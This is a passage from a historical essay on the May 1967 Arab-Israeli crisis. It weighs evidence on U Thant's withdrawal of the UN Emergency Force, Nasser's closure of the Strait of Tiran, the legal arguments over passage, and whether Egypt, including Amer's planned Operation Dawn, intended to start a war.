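Franco goes further and argues that Amer had the letter sent without Nasser's knowledge. Nasser had considered removing the force several times in 1965 and 1966, sometimes at Amer's request, but had decided against it. The letter went from one general to another, and the Egyptian foreign ministry did not know what was in it. In Franco's view, Nasser then had to go along with it to avoid seeming to have lost control of his government.

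This is possible, but a hurried decision by Nasser and Amer together would also explain why the diplomats knew nothing. Fawzi says both men already wanted the force gone. Parker records that on 26 May Nasser told Arab trade unionists that "once we were fully prepared we could ask UNEF to leave", and that this had happened. Nasser was boasting after a success, but he was also accepting responsibility for a decision that Franco attributes to Amer.

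### Did U Thant's answer push Nasser further?

Hilmy (2015), in *Sovereignty, Peacekeeping, and the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF), Suez 1956-1967*, argues that Nasser did not expect U Thant to insist that the UN force either stay in full or leave completely. Egypt had sent troops into Sinai in 1958 and 1960 without removing the force, and its leaders thought they could do so again. After U Thant's answer, they could either cancel their request and lose face or accept a complete withdrawal. Hilmy is the son of the Egyptian general who dealt with the force, and he repeats unproven claims that the United States took part in the war, but the precedents he cites make this argument plausible.

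U Thant's refusal to move only some of the troops made sense on the Sinai frontier, where UN soldiers behind the Egyptian army could not separate it from Israel's. It made less sense at Sharm el-Sheikh, where thirty-two men watched over a strait. He could have offered to keep those men and the troops in Gaza in place, even if the posts in between had to close. Such an offer would have tested whether Egypt wanted less than a full withdrawal. His public announcement about a withdrawal request also made it harder for Nasser to back down.

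Nasser still had time to change course. About forty-one hours passed between U Thant's answer and the formal request, while Egyptian troops kept taking posts. If Nasser had wanted to keep the force in Gaza, he could have told U Thant so, or asked him to come to Cairo before making a final decision. Instead, Riad warned U Thant not to appeal. U Thant's answer may have removed Egypt's option of keeping the force in Gaza, but it does not explain why Egypt showed so little interest in other compromises.

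According to Parker's summary, Nasser's confidant Heikal later alleged that Ralph Bunche, an American UN under-secretary-general, acted for a hidden group in Washington and deliberately made a partial withdrawal impossible. Heikal claimed that this forced Nasser to occupy Sharm el-Sheikh and then to close the strait.

Heikal was right that the UN refused a partial withdrawal. Bunche may well have helped to draft the refusal, since he advised U Thant on peacekeeping. But U Thant delivered it himself, and the reason he gave makes sense without a plot. According to the State Department historians, American officials were dismayed when he agreed to withdraw the force, which is hard to reconcile with an American plan to remove it. And if Mokhtar demanded Sharm el-Sheikh on 16 May, Egypt wanted the post before Bunche could have forced Nasser to take it.

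### The agreement of 1956

The General Assembly created the force in November 1956, while Israeli, British and French troops were still in Egypt. The force could enter only with Egypt's consent, because the Assembly had not created it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council impose measures on a state. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld went to Cairo to settle the terms.

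In what became known as the "good faith" accord, Egypt declared that its acceptance of the Assembly's resolution of 5 November would guide it, in good faith, when it used its sovereign rights over the force. The UN declared that it was willing to keep the force there "until its task is completed". The accord contained no procedure for what to do if Egypt thought the task was finished and the UN disagreed.

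Egypt thought it had kept the right to end its consent to the force. A week after the accord was published, its foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi (not the general), compared the force to a fire brigade. He told the Assembly that firemen who had put out a fire could not "claim the right of deciding not to leave the house".

Hammarskjöld thought he had limited Egypt's right to request the UN force's withdrawal. In *Aide Memoire*, a private note dated 5 August, Hammarskjöld (1957) wrote that this constitutional right was undisputed, but that he had set out to make any request depend on whether the force had completed its task. If Egypt asked the troops to leave, the matter would go at once to the General Assembly. If the Assembly found the task unfinished and Egypt still insisted, Egypt would be breaking its agreement with the UN.

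Hammarskjöld described seven hours of argument with Nasser on 17 November 1956. Nasser objected that the UN had defined the task very loosely, so he could not predict how much he would be restricting himself. Three times, Hammarskjöld threatened to propose the immediate withdrawal of the UN troops unless they agreed. Nasser could not easily ignore the threat because foreign armies were still on Egyptian soil.

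The note became public in June 1967, after the war, and critics used it against U Thant. JTA's *Secret Document on U.N. Forces in Egypt Reveals Withdrawal Was Premature* described it as a private agreement that Nasser would not order the force out until both sides agreed its work was done. The Egyptian delegation replied that its government had never known of the note and was not bound by it, according to JTA's *Thant Mum on the Document Egyptians Claim Lack of Knowledge*. U Thant wrote that the note was in no official UN file and had no standing.

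The note is good evidence of what Hammarskjöld wanted, but weaker evidence that Egypt agreed to it. By his own account, he cabled on 9 November 1956 that the troops could not stay "unless Egypt continues to consent", and Egypt rejected his interpretation on the 13th. He then warned that he might have to take the dispute to the Assembly. When Egypt let the troops in, he took this as tacit agreement, but the Egyptians could equally have thought he had given way.

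U Thant also based an answer on the accord itself. He argued in his June report that the force's task in November 1956 was to secure and supervise the end of the fighting. The Assembly gave it the job of guarding the line and Sharm el-Sheikh only in February 1957, and Hammarskjöld said then that these new functions needed further Egyptian consent. U Thant concluded that Egypt's promise of November 1956 could not limit its rights over work the force took on later. This is a persuasive reading of the text, although few people in 1957 can have expected the force to leave without any debate.

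Even if Hammarskjöld was right, the Assembly could only have declared Egypt in breach of its promise, not made it keep the troops. His note therefore supports the criticism that U Thant should have taken more time, but it does not show that the force could have stayed.

### Did U Thant agree too quickly?

Franco calls U Thant's quick acceptance of Egypt's demand his second "fatal mistake", the first being his all-or-nothing answer. U Thant knew that the contributing countries disagreed about the demand, and even a fruitless debate could have gained time. Carroll (2005), in *From peace(keeping) to war*, notes that the force's abrupt removal is seen as one of the factors that led to the war.

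In his United Nations report of 26 May, U Thant replied that the force had lost the basis for its presence once Egypt withdrew its consent. It was in growing danger and would soon have fallen apart, because some governments would have taken their soldiers home, as two had already told him. India and Yugoslavia, which took Egypt's side, provided 1,557 of the force's 3,378 men. The Yugoslavs also held the threatened posts in Sinai, so he could hardly have kept a force there without them.

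By 26 June, after the war, U Thant was answering many more complaints. He wrote that he had consulted the Advisory Committee, which the General Assembly had set up in 1956 with the power to request a meeting of the Assembly. Some members told him on 18 May that Egypt's demand was unacceptable and that the Security Council or the Assembly should decide, but nobody proposed calling the Assembly.

The General Assembly was already meeting on other matters, but adding the UN force to its agenda would have required a two-thirds majority, or 82 votes. The next regular session was about four months away. U Thant also doubted that the Assembly or the Security Council would have voted to keep the troops in Egypt by force.

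Israel complained that U Thant had broken a promise. According to an Israeli account published by the Washington Institute, Eban told Western ambassadors that under the understandings of 1957 only the General Assembly could decide to remove the force. In the surviving record of his talks with Israel, Hammarskjöld was less definite. He said that "an indicated procedure" would be to inform the Advisory Committee, which would determine whether to involve the Assembly. U Thant followed that procedure, but he met the committee only after telling Egypt what he would do.

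His claim that the force was already useless when the request arrived is only partly convincing. Egyptian soldiers had taken several posts in Sinai, but his chronology lists none lost in Gaza. In a June report, he wrote that Egyptian troops had also made the positions at Sharm el-Sheikh ineffective before the request. But he also recorded there that when Egyptian officers demanded the camp on 18 May, the Yugoslav commander told them he had no instructions to hand it over. Egyptian troops did not occupy Sharm el-Sheikh until 21 May.

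U Thant could have used those days better. On the 18th he raised the idea of going to Cairo, and Egypt replied that he would be welcome as soon as possible. He could have left that night and delayed his formal answer until he had seen Nasser. Instead he agreed to the withdrawal and left on the 22nd, the day Nasser announced that he was closing the strait. An earlier trip might have failed, given Riad's warning, and each day of delay would have put lightly armed men at some risk. But he would at least have been negotiating before giving Egypt everything it asked for.

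### Israel's refusal to host the force

In February 1957 the General Assembly called for the force to be stationed on the Egyptian-Israeli armistice line, and Hammarskjöld wanted units on both sides of it. Israel refused. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had told parliament the previous November that Israel would "on no account" accept a foreign force on its territory or in the areas it had occupied.

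Israel had warned in November 1956 that the arrangement was weak because it depended on Egypt alone. Its representative told the Assembly that Egypt could prepare for war "behind the screen of this Force" and dismiss it once it was ready. U Thant quoted the warning in June 1967, but argued that the remedy had been to put troops on both sides, which Israel had prevented.

On the morning of 18 May U Thant asked the Israeli ambassador, Gideon Rafael, about moving the force to Israel's side of the border. Rafael said this would be entirely unacceptable. Amer made the same suggestion to the Soviet ambassador, saying that if Israel feared an invasion it could take the UN troops on its own territory.

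Hilmy concludes from Israel's refusal to host the UN force that Israel was only pretending to fear Egypt and wanted no UN troops in the way of its own attack. But Israel had been refusing for more than ten years, so the refusal is weak evidence of its plans in May 1967. Moving the force would also have left the strait unguarded, since Sharm el-Sheikh was on the Egyptian side. Still, a UN presence in Israel might have slowed a war on the Sinai frontier. U Thant was right that Israel, in refusing the force, had used the same sovereign right that Egypt was now using to remove it.

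### What changed on the ground

U Thant ordered an "orderly" withdrawal over several weeks, and the first troops left only on 29 May. From 19 May, however, the UN force no longer guarded the line. Rikhye had orders to stop observation flights, bring his men back to their camps and avoid any clash with the Egyptians. Moscow accepted the result.

The force had never been strong enough to stop an army. About 1,800 of its men were available to police the line, and they could fire only in self-defence as a last resort. It had worked because Egypt kept its own soldiers out of a buffer zone, in which UN patrols could stop infiltrators. Egypt ended that arrangement when it moved its troops to the border. Egyptian and Israeli soldiers faced each other directly for the first time in ten years. U Thant warned in his United Nations report of 19 May that local clashes could easily grow into heavy fighting.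 He was especially worried about Sharm el-Sheikh and about Gaza, where 307,000 refugees lived and the Palestine Liberation Army had a substantial force.

The Canadians, whom Egypt's friends accused of favouring Israel, had flown out by 31 May, but nearly all the other UN troops were still in Gaza and Sinai when Israel attacked on 5 June. Fifteen of them died in the war, fourteen Indians and a Brazilian. Israeli aircraft strafed one of their convoys, and artillery and mortar fire hit their camps. The survivors left through the Israeli port of Ashdod, and Rikhye followed on 17 June.

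The UN had only thirty-two soldiers at Sharm el-Sheikh, but their departure mattered most. While they were there, Nasser could let Israeli ships pass and blame the arrangement made after the 1956 war. Once Egyptian troops held the post, he would have to stop the ships or be seen to let them through.

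## Why did closing the Strait of Tiran make war likely?

Closing the strait made war likely because Israel had said since 1957 that it would fight if Egypt stopped Israeli ships there. Nasser knew this when he announced the closure on 22 May 1967. He expected either a political victory or a war that Egypt could survive, although Egyptian planners had reported the previous December that the army was not ready to face Israel. Egypt still said its army was in Sinai to protect Syria, but closing the strait did nothing to protect Syria.

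### The meeting at Nasser's house

Nasser and a handful of colleagues decided to close the strait. In a speech on 23 July 1967, he said that the ruling party's Supreme Executive Committee had met at his home on 22 May. He said he had told its members that the chance of war was 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent when the army first moved into Sinai. But Sadat, who was there, wrote in his memoir that Nasser said the troops in Sinai had already made war an even chance and that closing the strait would make it certain. The estimates in Parker's sources range from 50 to 100 per cent.

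According to Sadat, he and Nasser discussed the closure with Amer, Prime Minister Sidqi Soliman, Zakaria Mohieddin, Hussein el-Shafei and Ali Sabri. Nasser asked Amer whether the armed forces were ready. Amer pointed to his neck and staked his head on their readiness, saying that everything was in excellent shape. Only Soliman objected. He asked Nasser to be more patient because he was worried about the economy and Egypt's development plans. The others, including Sadat, supported the closure.

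Both accounts date from after the defeat. Nasser had reason to remember a lower risk, because it made him look less reckless. Sadat published his memoir after Nasser and Amer had died, and it puts most of the blame on Amer, though Sadat admitted that he had favoured the closure himself. The two men agree that Nasser told the meeting that war was a serious possibility. The CIA study of 1970, written from the outside, concluded instead that Nasser probably did not expect Israel to attack and thought he could make large political gains at modest risk. He may have warned his colleagues of war so that they would share the responsibility, while privately hoping to avoid war.

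Amer was the only serving commander at the meeting, so the others had to rely on his word about the army. Egyptian troops had occupied Sharm el-Sheikh the day before, and according to some histories, Amer also argued for the closure because he did not think they could stand there and watch ships flying the Israeli flag sail past.

That evening Nasser and Amer visited the air base at Bir Gifgafa in Sinai, where Nasser told the pilots about the decision. He said that by occupying Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt was giving "tangible expression" to its rights and sovereignty over the gulf (translation from the Center for Online Judaic Studies' *May 23, 1967 The Six-Day War*). The ban covered Israeli ships and "other ships carrying strategic cargoes to Israel", according to the wording the legal scholar Leo Gross quotes in *Passage Through the Strait of Tiran and in the Gulf of Aqaba*.

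U Thant was on his way to Cairo when he heard that Nasser had announced the closure. If Nasser had waited one more day, U Thant could have asked him in person to leave the strait open. Nasser avoided having to agree or refuse, whether or not he timed the announcement for this purpose.

### What Israel was told in 1957

Before it gave up Sharm el-Sheikh in 1957, Israel wanted some guarantee for its shipping. On 11 February 1957 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in *Aide-memoire from Secretary of State Dulles to Ambassador Eban* that the gulf "comprehends international waters" and that no nation had the right to prevent free and innocent passage through it. "Innocent passage" means that a ship sails through another state's waters without threatening that state. Unless a body such as the International Court of Justice decided otherwise, Dulles added, the United States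 was prepared to send its own ships through and to join others in securing general recognition of the right, but he did not promise to open the strait by force.

On 1 March 1957 Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, told the UN General Assembly that Israel would regard armed interference with its ships in the strait as an attack, entitling it to defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Israel withdrew from Sharm el-Sheikh that month.

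In the *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Arab Capitals* of 3 June 1967, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told his ambassadors that Israel had drafted this declaration in consultation with Dulles and that Washington had endorsed it. Rusk wrote that Egypt had known of these positions and had not accepted them, but had benefited from them because they got the Israeli army out of Sinai.

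Israel therefore saw the closure as a breach of the terms on which it had withdrawn. Egypt could answer that it had never agreed to those terms, and that Israel should not be rewarded for leaving land it had invaded. Either way, Israel had said how it would respond to a closure, and Nasser could not have misunderstood.

### Oil, trade and Israel's threats

Egypt already barred Israeli ships from the Suez Canal, so the port of Eilat gave Israel its only direct sea route to Asia and East Africa. Israel also received most of its oil there, from Iran. Few Israeli-flagged ships used the port by 1967, and foreign tankers carried the oil, so Egypt's ban on strategic cargoes could do more economic damage than its ban on Israeli ships. Rusk called the free passage of crude oil "a major part" of the dispute.

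Closing the strait would have hurt Israel's economy only slowly, because Israel had Mediterranean ports and could have bought oil elsewhere at a higher price. On economic grounds alone, the government could have waited for months.

Israel's leaders were especially worried about what would happen if they did nothing. For ten years they had said that closing the strait would be a casus belli, an act that justifies war. If Egypt went unpunished, Syria would have less reason to fear Israel's warnings about guerrilla raids, and Nasser would have less reason to believe that Israel would fight over anything else. He would also have undone the main results of the 1956 war within a week, by removing the UN force and closing the strait. Letting the threat lapse would have been riskier than usual because an Egyptian army was on Israel's border and Arab governments were uniting behind Nasser.

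Waiting was also expensive for Israel, which had called up its reserves and could not keep so many workers in uniform for long. Rusk wrote that Israelis believed their position was getting worse because Arab forces were still building up. At the end of May, Eban told reporters that Israel would act alone if it had to and would wait weeks rather than months.

Israel nevertheless gave diplomacy about two weeks, and by the end of that time it wanted more than an open strait. According to the CIA, the labour minister, Yigal Allon, said on 1 June that a clash was inevitable unless Egypt lifted the blockade and withdrew its troops, and Israel's borders had some protection from guerrillas. By then, reopening the strait might not have prevented war, but it is hard to see how Israel could have avoided war while the strait stayed shut. Rusk told his ambassadors that asking Israel to accept the closure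 would do no good, "because Israel will fight and we could not restrain her".

The American effort to reopen the strait did not reassure Israel either. Britain had proposed that maritime nations declare their support for free passage, and perhaps back the declaration with a naval force. The United States took up the idea on 24 May but did not cable a draft declaration to its embassies until 31 May, according to the State Department's historians. They think Israel went to war when its government realised the international effort would not work.

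### Did Egypt have the right to close the strait?

Egypt's case began with geography, since the usable channel runs between the Sinai coast and the island of Tiran, close to the Egyptian shore. In Cairo, Egyptian leaders told U Thant that these were territorial waters where Egypt had a right to control shipping. At the Security Council, Egypt called the strait a national waterway under absolute Arab sovereignty.

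Egypt also argued that the armistice of 1949 had suspended the war with Israel without ending it. A state at war does not have to let enemy ships, or cargoes that help the enemy's army, sail past its coast. Egypt added that Israel had no proper claim to a port on the gulf, because its troops had occupied the site of Eilat in March 1949, after the Egyptian-Israeli armistice.

Egypt's view had support in Saudi Arabia, which also has a coast on the gulf, even though the Saudi government was Nasser's enemy in Yemen. On 23 May the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, told an executive of the oil company ARAMCO that he flatly disagreed with the American position, according to a memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library.

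Israel and the United States argued that Egypt had to let ships through the strait because it led to another country's port, even if the channel lay in Egyptian waters. A 1958 convention on the territorial sea stated this rule, but Egypt had not joined it. In 1951, the Security Council had also rejected Egypt's claim that it was still at war with Israel, when it told Egypt to stop restricting ships bound for Israel through the Suez Canal. Egypt had ignored that resolution.

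An earlier assurance further weakened Egypt's case. In January 1950 Egypt occupied Tiran and neighbouring Sanafir and told the United States that it did not mean to obstruct innocent passage and that the channel would "remain free as in the past", according to the Center for Online Judaic Studies' *February 17, 1957 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1953-1959)*. Egypt could reply that an enemy's passage was never innocent, but the part of the note that Dulles quoted made no such exception.

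Israel had the better argument on the right of passage, though not an overwhelming one. Whether the closure justified war was a separate question. Johnson called a blockade illegal on 23 May, but six days later the office of the State Department's legal adviser doubted that closing the strait was an act of aggression that would justify using force against Egypt. Parker found the office's view in the department's internal history of the crisis.

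The lawyers' doubt fits the wording of the 1957 declaration. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an "armed attack", and Rusk described the declaration as giving Israel the right to protect its ships "if fired upon". By late May Egypt had threatened to fire on Israeli ships but had not done so. Israel could have sent a ship to the strait, and an Egyptian attack on it would have strengthened Israel's legal case. But sending a ship would have warned Egypt that war was coming, and Israel's air force depended on surprise.

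Some American diplomats objected even to using an international force to reopen the strait. Hugh Smythe, the ambassador in Damascus, argued on 29 May that the United States was committed to opposing aggression from any side, including an "aggressive act" to reopen the strait. His view appears in the notes to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Syria to the Department of State*.

A court might have settled the dispute. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume XIX, Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1967*, Egypt reportedly told Rusk after the war that it would abide by a World Court ruling on the gulf. But a ruling would have taken months or years, and Israel would have wanted the strait open in the meantime.

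### How firmly did Egypt enforce the closure?

Egypt signaled publicly that it was serious about the blockade. *Al-Ahram* said that the navy had mined the entrance to the gulf and that Israeli ships would be "exposed to fire" if they tried to pass. Papers Past's *Tension Mounts in Middle East* reported that a cruiser, four torpedo boats and two submarines had gone through the Suez Canal, apparently heading for the strait. Time's *Middle East* also reported guns on the heights at Sharm el-Sheikh and jets on patrol.

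The Egyptian navy probably did much less than this suggests. Rikhye, the UN commander, later wrote that the navy searched a couple of ships and then relaxed the blockade. He was in Gaza, so he must have heard this from others. The story about mines is also uncertain, because *Al-Ahram* had reason to exaggerate, but a merchant captain would avoid a reported minefield whether or not it was there.

Egypt may have wanted to claim the right to close the strait without having to sink any ships. Badran's promise in Moscow that Egypt would not attack American ships is consistent with this. But loose enforcement did little to calm Israel, because Egypt could tighten it at any time and an Israeli ship could not test it without risking attack.

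One American planning paper said there was a "high probability" that Egypt would attack a naval force sent to test the blockade, and expressed doubt that American destroyers could outgun the shore batteries. This surprised Pentagon civilians, who pointed out in comments that the State Department later published that aircraft from the Sixth Fleet could reach the strait and stay there for 30 to 40 minutes. Even so, few governments wanted to volunteer to reopen the strait because it looked dangerous.

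### What U Thant heard in Cairo

U Thant was in Cairo from the afternoon of 23 May until the 25th. Nasser and Riad assured him that Egypt would not attack Israel first. They said they wanted to return to the conditions before 1956, with both sides fully observing the armistice agreement.

Egypt had kept Israeli ships out of the gulf before 1956, so this moderate-sounding offer meant peace only if Nasser could keep the strait closed to them. U Thant warned his hosts that restricting passage could have dangerous consequences. In his United Nations report of 26 May he wrote that a clash over the strait would "inevitably set off a general conflict in the Near East".

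He asked all sides for a "breathing spell" to let tension subside. He also suggested that Israel return to its joint armistice commission with Egypt, so that the UN would again have some presence on that border. According to Parker's summary of Heikal, Egypt agreed not to fire first and to observe a period of restraint, and it later believed that it had two weeks.

Eugene Rostow told the Israeli ambassador, Harman, in late May that Washington could accept a moratorium of two or three weeks, but that the key issue was whether Egypt would agree not to blockade the strait during that time. Rusk told senators on 1 June that if Nasser insisted on keeping the strait closed during a breathing space, "we have a major crisis indeed", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

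| Version of the pause | What would happen in the strait |
|---|---|
| U Thant, 26 May | Everyone would "forego belligerence"; his report does not specify which ships could pass |
| Egypt | Egypt would not fire first, but would keep its right to bar Israeli ships and strategic goods |
| Rostow, late May | Egypt would not enforce a blockade for two or three weeks |
| Rusk, 3 June | Peaceful traffic would pass, including crude oil, and Israel would keep its right of passage in principle |

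Rusk's idea came closest to a compromise. Tankers under other flags could have supplied Israel, and Nasser could have kept saying that the Israeli flag was banned. Rusk stressed that this was not an American proposal, only a possible standstill while the diplomats talked. Egypt had shown little interest in such arrangements. According to a Reuter report of 26 May in Papers Past, Egypt had already rejected a suggestion that it guarantee free shipping before sending troops to Sharm el-Sheikh. Its soldiers had by then been there for five days. Johnson's envoy Charles Yost, who was in Cairo at the end of the month, concluded that Nasser would not back down.

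### Why Egypt thought it could take the risk

At the odds of war Nasser gave, closing the strait made sense only if he had great confidence in his army. Suppose that Egypt would gain one unit from closing the strait without a war, lose ten from a crushing defeat, and neither gain nor lose from any other war. If the chance of war was 50 per cent, the closure was worthwhile only if Egypt's chance of being crushed in that war was below 10 per cent. If the chance of war was 80 per cent, the limit was 2.5 per cent. If war was certain, as in Sadat's version, the closure was worthwhile only if Nasser expected to gain something from fighting.

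Nasser may have expected the closure to lead to war. In 1956 Egypt had lost the fighting but recovered its territory through outside pressure, and he had come out of the war a hero. Many Egyptians also believed that Britain and France, not Israel, had beaten them. According to the CIA study, Nasser wanted Soviet support mainly to keep Western forces out this time. He probably expected a long war in which Soviet weapons would keep his army going, rather than an Israeli victory within days.

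Nasser also hoped that the United States would hold Israel back. After the war he said he had counted on this, but Riad recalled that Nasser had dismissed Johnson's assurances as insincere. Nasser may have made up the explanation later, or he may have distrusted Johnson's friendship but still assumed that Washington had its own reasons to prevent a war.

Nasser's commanders encouraged him. The air force chief, Sidqi Mahmud, told him before the war that losses would "not exceed 10%", according to Al Majalla's *The 1967 Naksa relived through the memoirs of Abdel Nasser's top generals*. The article also says Badran boasted that Egypt could destroy the American Sixth Fleet. By Parker's account, the Egyptian military had also calculated that Israel could fly only half as many sorties, or individual aircraft missions, as it did. Israeli ground crews could rearm and refuel aircraft very fast, so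 each aircraft could attack several times in a day.

Egypt's planners had given better advice in December 1966, when they warned against facing Israel with a third of the army in Yemen. The evidence for the planners' warning is late, since it comes from Marshal Abdel Ghani al-Gamasy's account in an Egyptian magazine in 1989, but American and Israeli intelligence had reached the same view. Soviet officials told Parker that Moscow had not. Parker suggests that Moscow's mistake may have reinforced Amer's and Nasser's confidence.

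Nasser may never have seen the planners' report, which went to Amer. But he knew how many of his soldiers were still in Yemen in May, and he had avoided fighting Israel for years because he thought the Arabs were not ready.

On 4 August 1967 Nasser told the party's Supreme Executive Committee that his regime's failures were "fundamentally rooted in fear" and that the situation was rotten at every level, according to minutes published by Al Manassa (2025). He was describing the whole system of government, but fear would also help to explain why bad news about the army did not stop him. An officer who contradicted Amer risked his career, and nobody at the 22 May meeting could check Amer's promise.

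US Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote on 3 June that both sides looked calmly on the prospect of a major war and expected to win it, so "someone is making a major miscalculation". American intelligence already indicated that Israel was militarily stronger.

### A crisis that no longer depended on Syria

The closure did nothing militarily to defend Syria. Sharm el-Sheikh is more than 300 miles from the Syrian border. Stopping a tanker there could not slow an Israeli advance from Galilee, and Egypt's army in Sinai was already forcing Israel to keep troops in the south. According to the CIA study, Egypt could have meant its mobilisation and the removal of the UN force as deterrents, but the blockade took the crisis to a more dangerous level.

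Nasser asked U Thant for a return to the conditions before 1956, a demand that concerned Egypt's own losses. He did not offer to reopen the strait in exchange for an Israeli promise to leave Syria alone, though Egypt's defenders could argue that the closure gave him something to bargain with and that he might have accepted such a trade. The closure also made an Israeli attack more likely, and an attack on Egypt would leave Syria without its protector.

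Until Egypt closed the strait on 22 May, an inspection of the Syrian border could still have given Egypt and Israel a way out of the crisis. After that, proving the Soviet report false would not have reopened the strait. Even if Moscow, which had not expected the closure, had withdrawn its warning, the two countries would still have had a reason to fight.

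## Did Egypt intend to go to war?

Egypt probably had no plan for war when it mobilised on 14 May 1967. Nasser wanted a political victory over Israel, and by the time he closed the Strait of Tiran he was willing to fight to keep that victory. Amer went further and prepared a surprise attack for 27 May, which never took place.

Historians disagree about whether Egypt intended to go to war partly because they mean different things by "intend". A leader can set out to start a war, do something he knows may cause one, or make one decision after another without settling what he wants.

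### Four meanings of intent

In the titles of their studies, L. Carl Brown (1991) asked whether Nasser had a plan or improvised, and Moshe Gat (2005) asked whether he followed a premeditated strategy or drifted inexorably into war. But a leader who has no plan for war can still decide to risk one partway through a crisis, so the table separates four claims about Egypt.

| Claim | What Egypt's leaders wanted | Evidence that would support it |
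|---|---|---|
| Planned attack | To strike Israel first | A dated order with Nasser's approval, and aircraft and tanks in position to carry it out |
| Confrontation | To undo the results of the 1956 war, even if Israel fought | An earlier wish to do so, and steps taken in the knowledge that Israel would probably fight |
| Political victory | To make gains and keep them without fighting | Promises not to fire first, diplomatic missions, and no new moves once Egypt had its gains |
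| Drift | Nothing settled | Hasty orders, changing aims, and no plan from before the crisis |

More than one of these claims can be true, because Nasser and Amer did not always want the same thing and Nasser's aims could have changed over the three weeks of the crisis. Some evidence also fits several claims. For example, a leader might promise not to fire first because he hopes to avoid war, or because he expects war and wants the world to blame his enemy.

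### Nasser's speeches of 22 and 26 May

According to the transcript that Parker quotes, Nasser denied in a speech on 22 May that he had a plan before 13 May. He was answering news agencies, which had attributed the troop movements to a well-laid plan. He also said that if the Jews threatened war, they were "welcome", because Egypt was ready.

On 26 May, Nasser told Arab trade unionists that Egypt had recently felt strong enough to win a battle with Israel and had decided to act on that basis. He claimed that his party had approved a plan, and said that moving to Sharm el-Sheikh "meant that we were ready to enter a general war with Israel".

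Nasser's speech of 26 May is the best public evidence that he had accepted the risk of war. But the plan he described was to remove the UN force and take Sharm el-Sheikh, not to attack Israel. Fawzi recalled that both leaders had long wanted the UN force gone. This suggests that they wanted a confrontation, but not that they planned an attack, because Egypt got the force removed without fighting Israel.

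In his best-known sentence from that day, Nasser said that if Israel attacked Syria or Egypt, the battle would be general "and our basic objective will be to destroy Israel". People who quote only the second half make a threat about what Egypt would do in a war sound like an announcement that it would start one. But the condition gave Israel little comfort, because Nasser had already made an Israeli attack much more likely by closing the strait.

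Parker thinks Nasser's own words can be read as evidence of either a plan or improvisation. He adds that most of the testimony from Nasser's and Amer's associates, though sometimes contradictory, describes the two men as reacting to events. The associates had a reason to remember it that way, because after the defeat a hasty reaction to a false report was easier to defend than a failed plan.

### The army in Sinai

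Eshkol estimated that Egypt had 80,000 troops in Sinai on 22 May. Estimates for 5 June vary. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, gives 80,000 to 90,000 from older accounts and 50,000, with 500 tanks, from declassified American documents. Other histories put the total at about 100,000.

Kurtulus concludes that the build-up had practically ended in the first phase of the crisis. That would fit a leader who wanted to keep his gains without adding to the danger. But if the figure of 100,000 is right, the build-up slowed but did not stop.

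The positions of the Egyptian troops are better evidence of Egypt's intentions than their number. A CIA appraisal that Kurtulus quotes called the positions in Sinai "defensive in character". The Fourth Armoured Division, the army's most effective striking force, was west of the Mitla and Gidi passes, on the far side of Sinai from Israel. From there it could stop an Israeli advance or follow up an Egyptian success, but it was badly placed to lead a surprise attack. Egypt's standing plan for a war in Sinai, code-named Qahir, was also defensive. Under it, the army would let the Israelis advance into the desert and then counter-attack.

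Egypt also had plans to invade Israel. In one that Karsh describes, an armoured division would break out of the Gaza Strip and capture Israeli border villages while another cut off the southern Negev, giving Egypt a land route to Jordan. His sources are Egyptian military memoirs and an internal Israeli army document that drew on intercepted Egyptian material. The plans were probably real, since the evidence comes from both sides. But Karsh argues that Nasser could carry them out only after an Israeli attack, when Egypt could call the invasion self-defence. If he is right, the plans show that Egypt was prepared to fight a large war, but not that it meant to start one.

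### Operation Dawn

Amer's Operation Dawn is the most direct evidence of a planned first strike. On 27 May, Egyptian aircraft were to bomb Israel's airfields, ports, cities and Dimona reactor. Tanks would then drive from northern Sinai across the Negev and cut Israel in two.

Accounts differ on why the attack did not happen, and each version implies something different about Nasser.

| Version | Why Egypt did not attack | What it implies about Nasser |
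|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning | Moscow told Nasser that the Americans knew of the plan, and he called it off | He allowed preparations for a first strike until the last hours |
| Political veto | Nasser thought a first strike would cost Egypt foreign support and bring in the United States | He was never willing to strike first |
| Contingency plan | Officers studied an attack, but nobody gave a final order | He may have had nothing to cancel |

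Oren tells the first version in *Six Days of War*. On 25 May, Israel sent Washington urgent messages that an Egyptian attack was imminent. The White House ordered an intelligence assessment, which found no basis for the claim, but the Americans still passed the warning on to Cairo and Moscow. According to the historian Tom Segev, Eshkol wrote on a copy of one of Israel's messages that it was all meant to create an alibi. If Eshkol was right, Israeli officials were exaggerating a threat while Amer was preparing a real attack.

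Nasser mentioned in his resignation broadcast that the Soviet envoy had appealed to him at night not to fire first. The appeal fits Oren's version, but it does not show that Nasser was about to attack, because Moscow was reacting to an American warning and would have sent the same appeal whether or not the warning was true.

In 2007 Kurtulus wrote that Oren's was the only account in the literature of an Egyptian decision to attack. He accepted Popp's objection, in *Stumbling decidedly into the Six-Day War* (2006), that Oren had departed from earlier research and from some witnesses' memories. Later opinion moved towards Oren. The historian Avner Cohen wrote for the war's fiftieth anniversary that it was "now widely believed" that Egypt had planned an air attack for the morning of 27 May, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Was the Six Day War fought in part over Israel's nuclear program?*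 But in 2013 the legal scholar John Quigley, quoted by Glickman, still maintained that there had been no indication that Egypt might attack.

The evidence about Nasser himself best fits the political veto. He had just promised U Thant that Egypt would not attack first. On 26 May, the day before the planned strike, his confidant Heikal explained in *Al-Ahram* why Egypt had to wait for Israel to begin. The article seems unlikely to have been a trick to put Israel off its guard, since Heikal also told his readers that war was inevitable.

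Amer probably prepared to strike while Nasser meant to wait, and the Soviet visit probably gave Nasser an urgent reason to make sure Amer obeyed. If so, Amer came within hours of starting a war that his president did not want to start. That is believable because Amer controlled the army and Nasser found it hard to overrule him.

### Dimona

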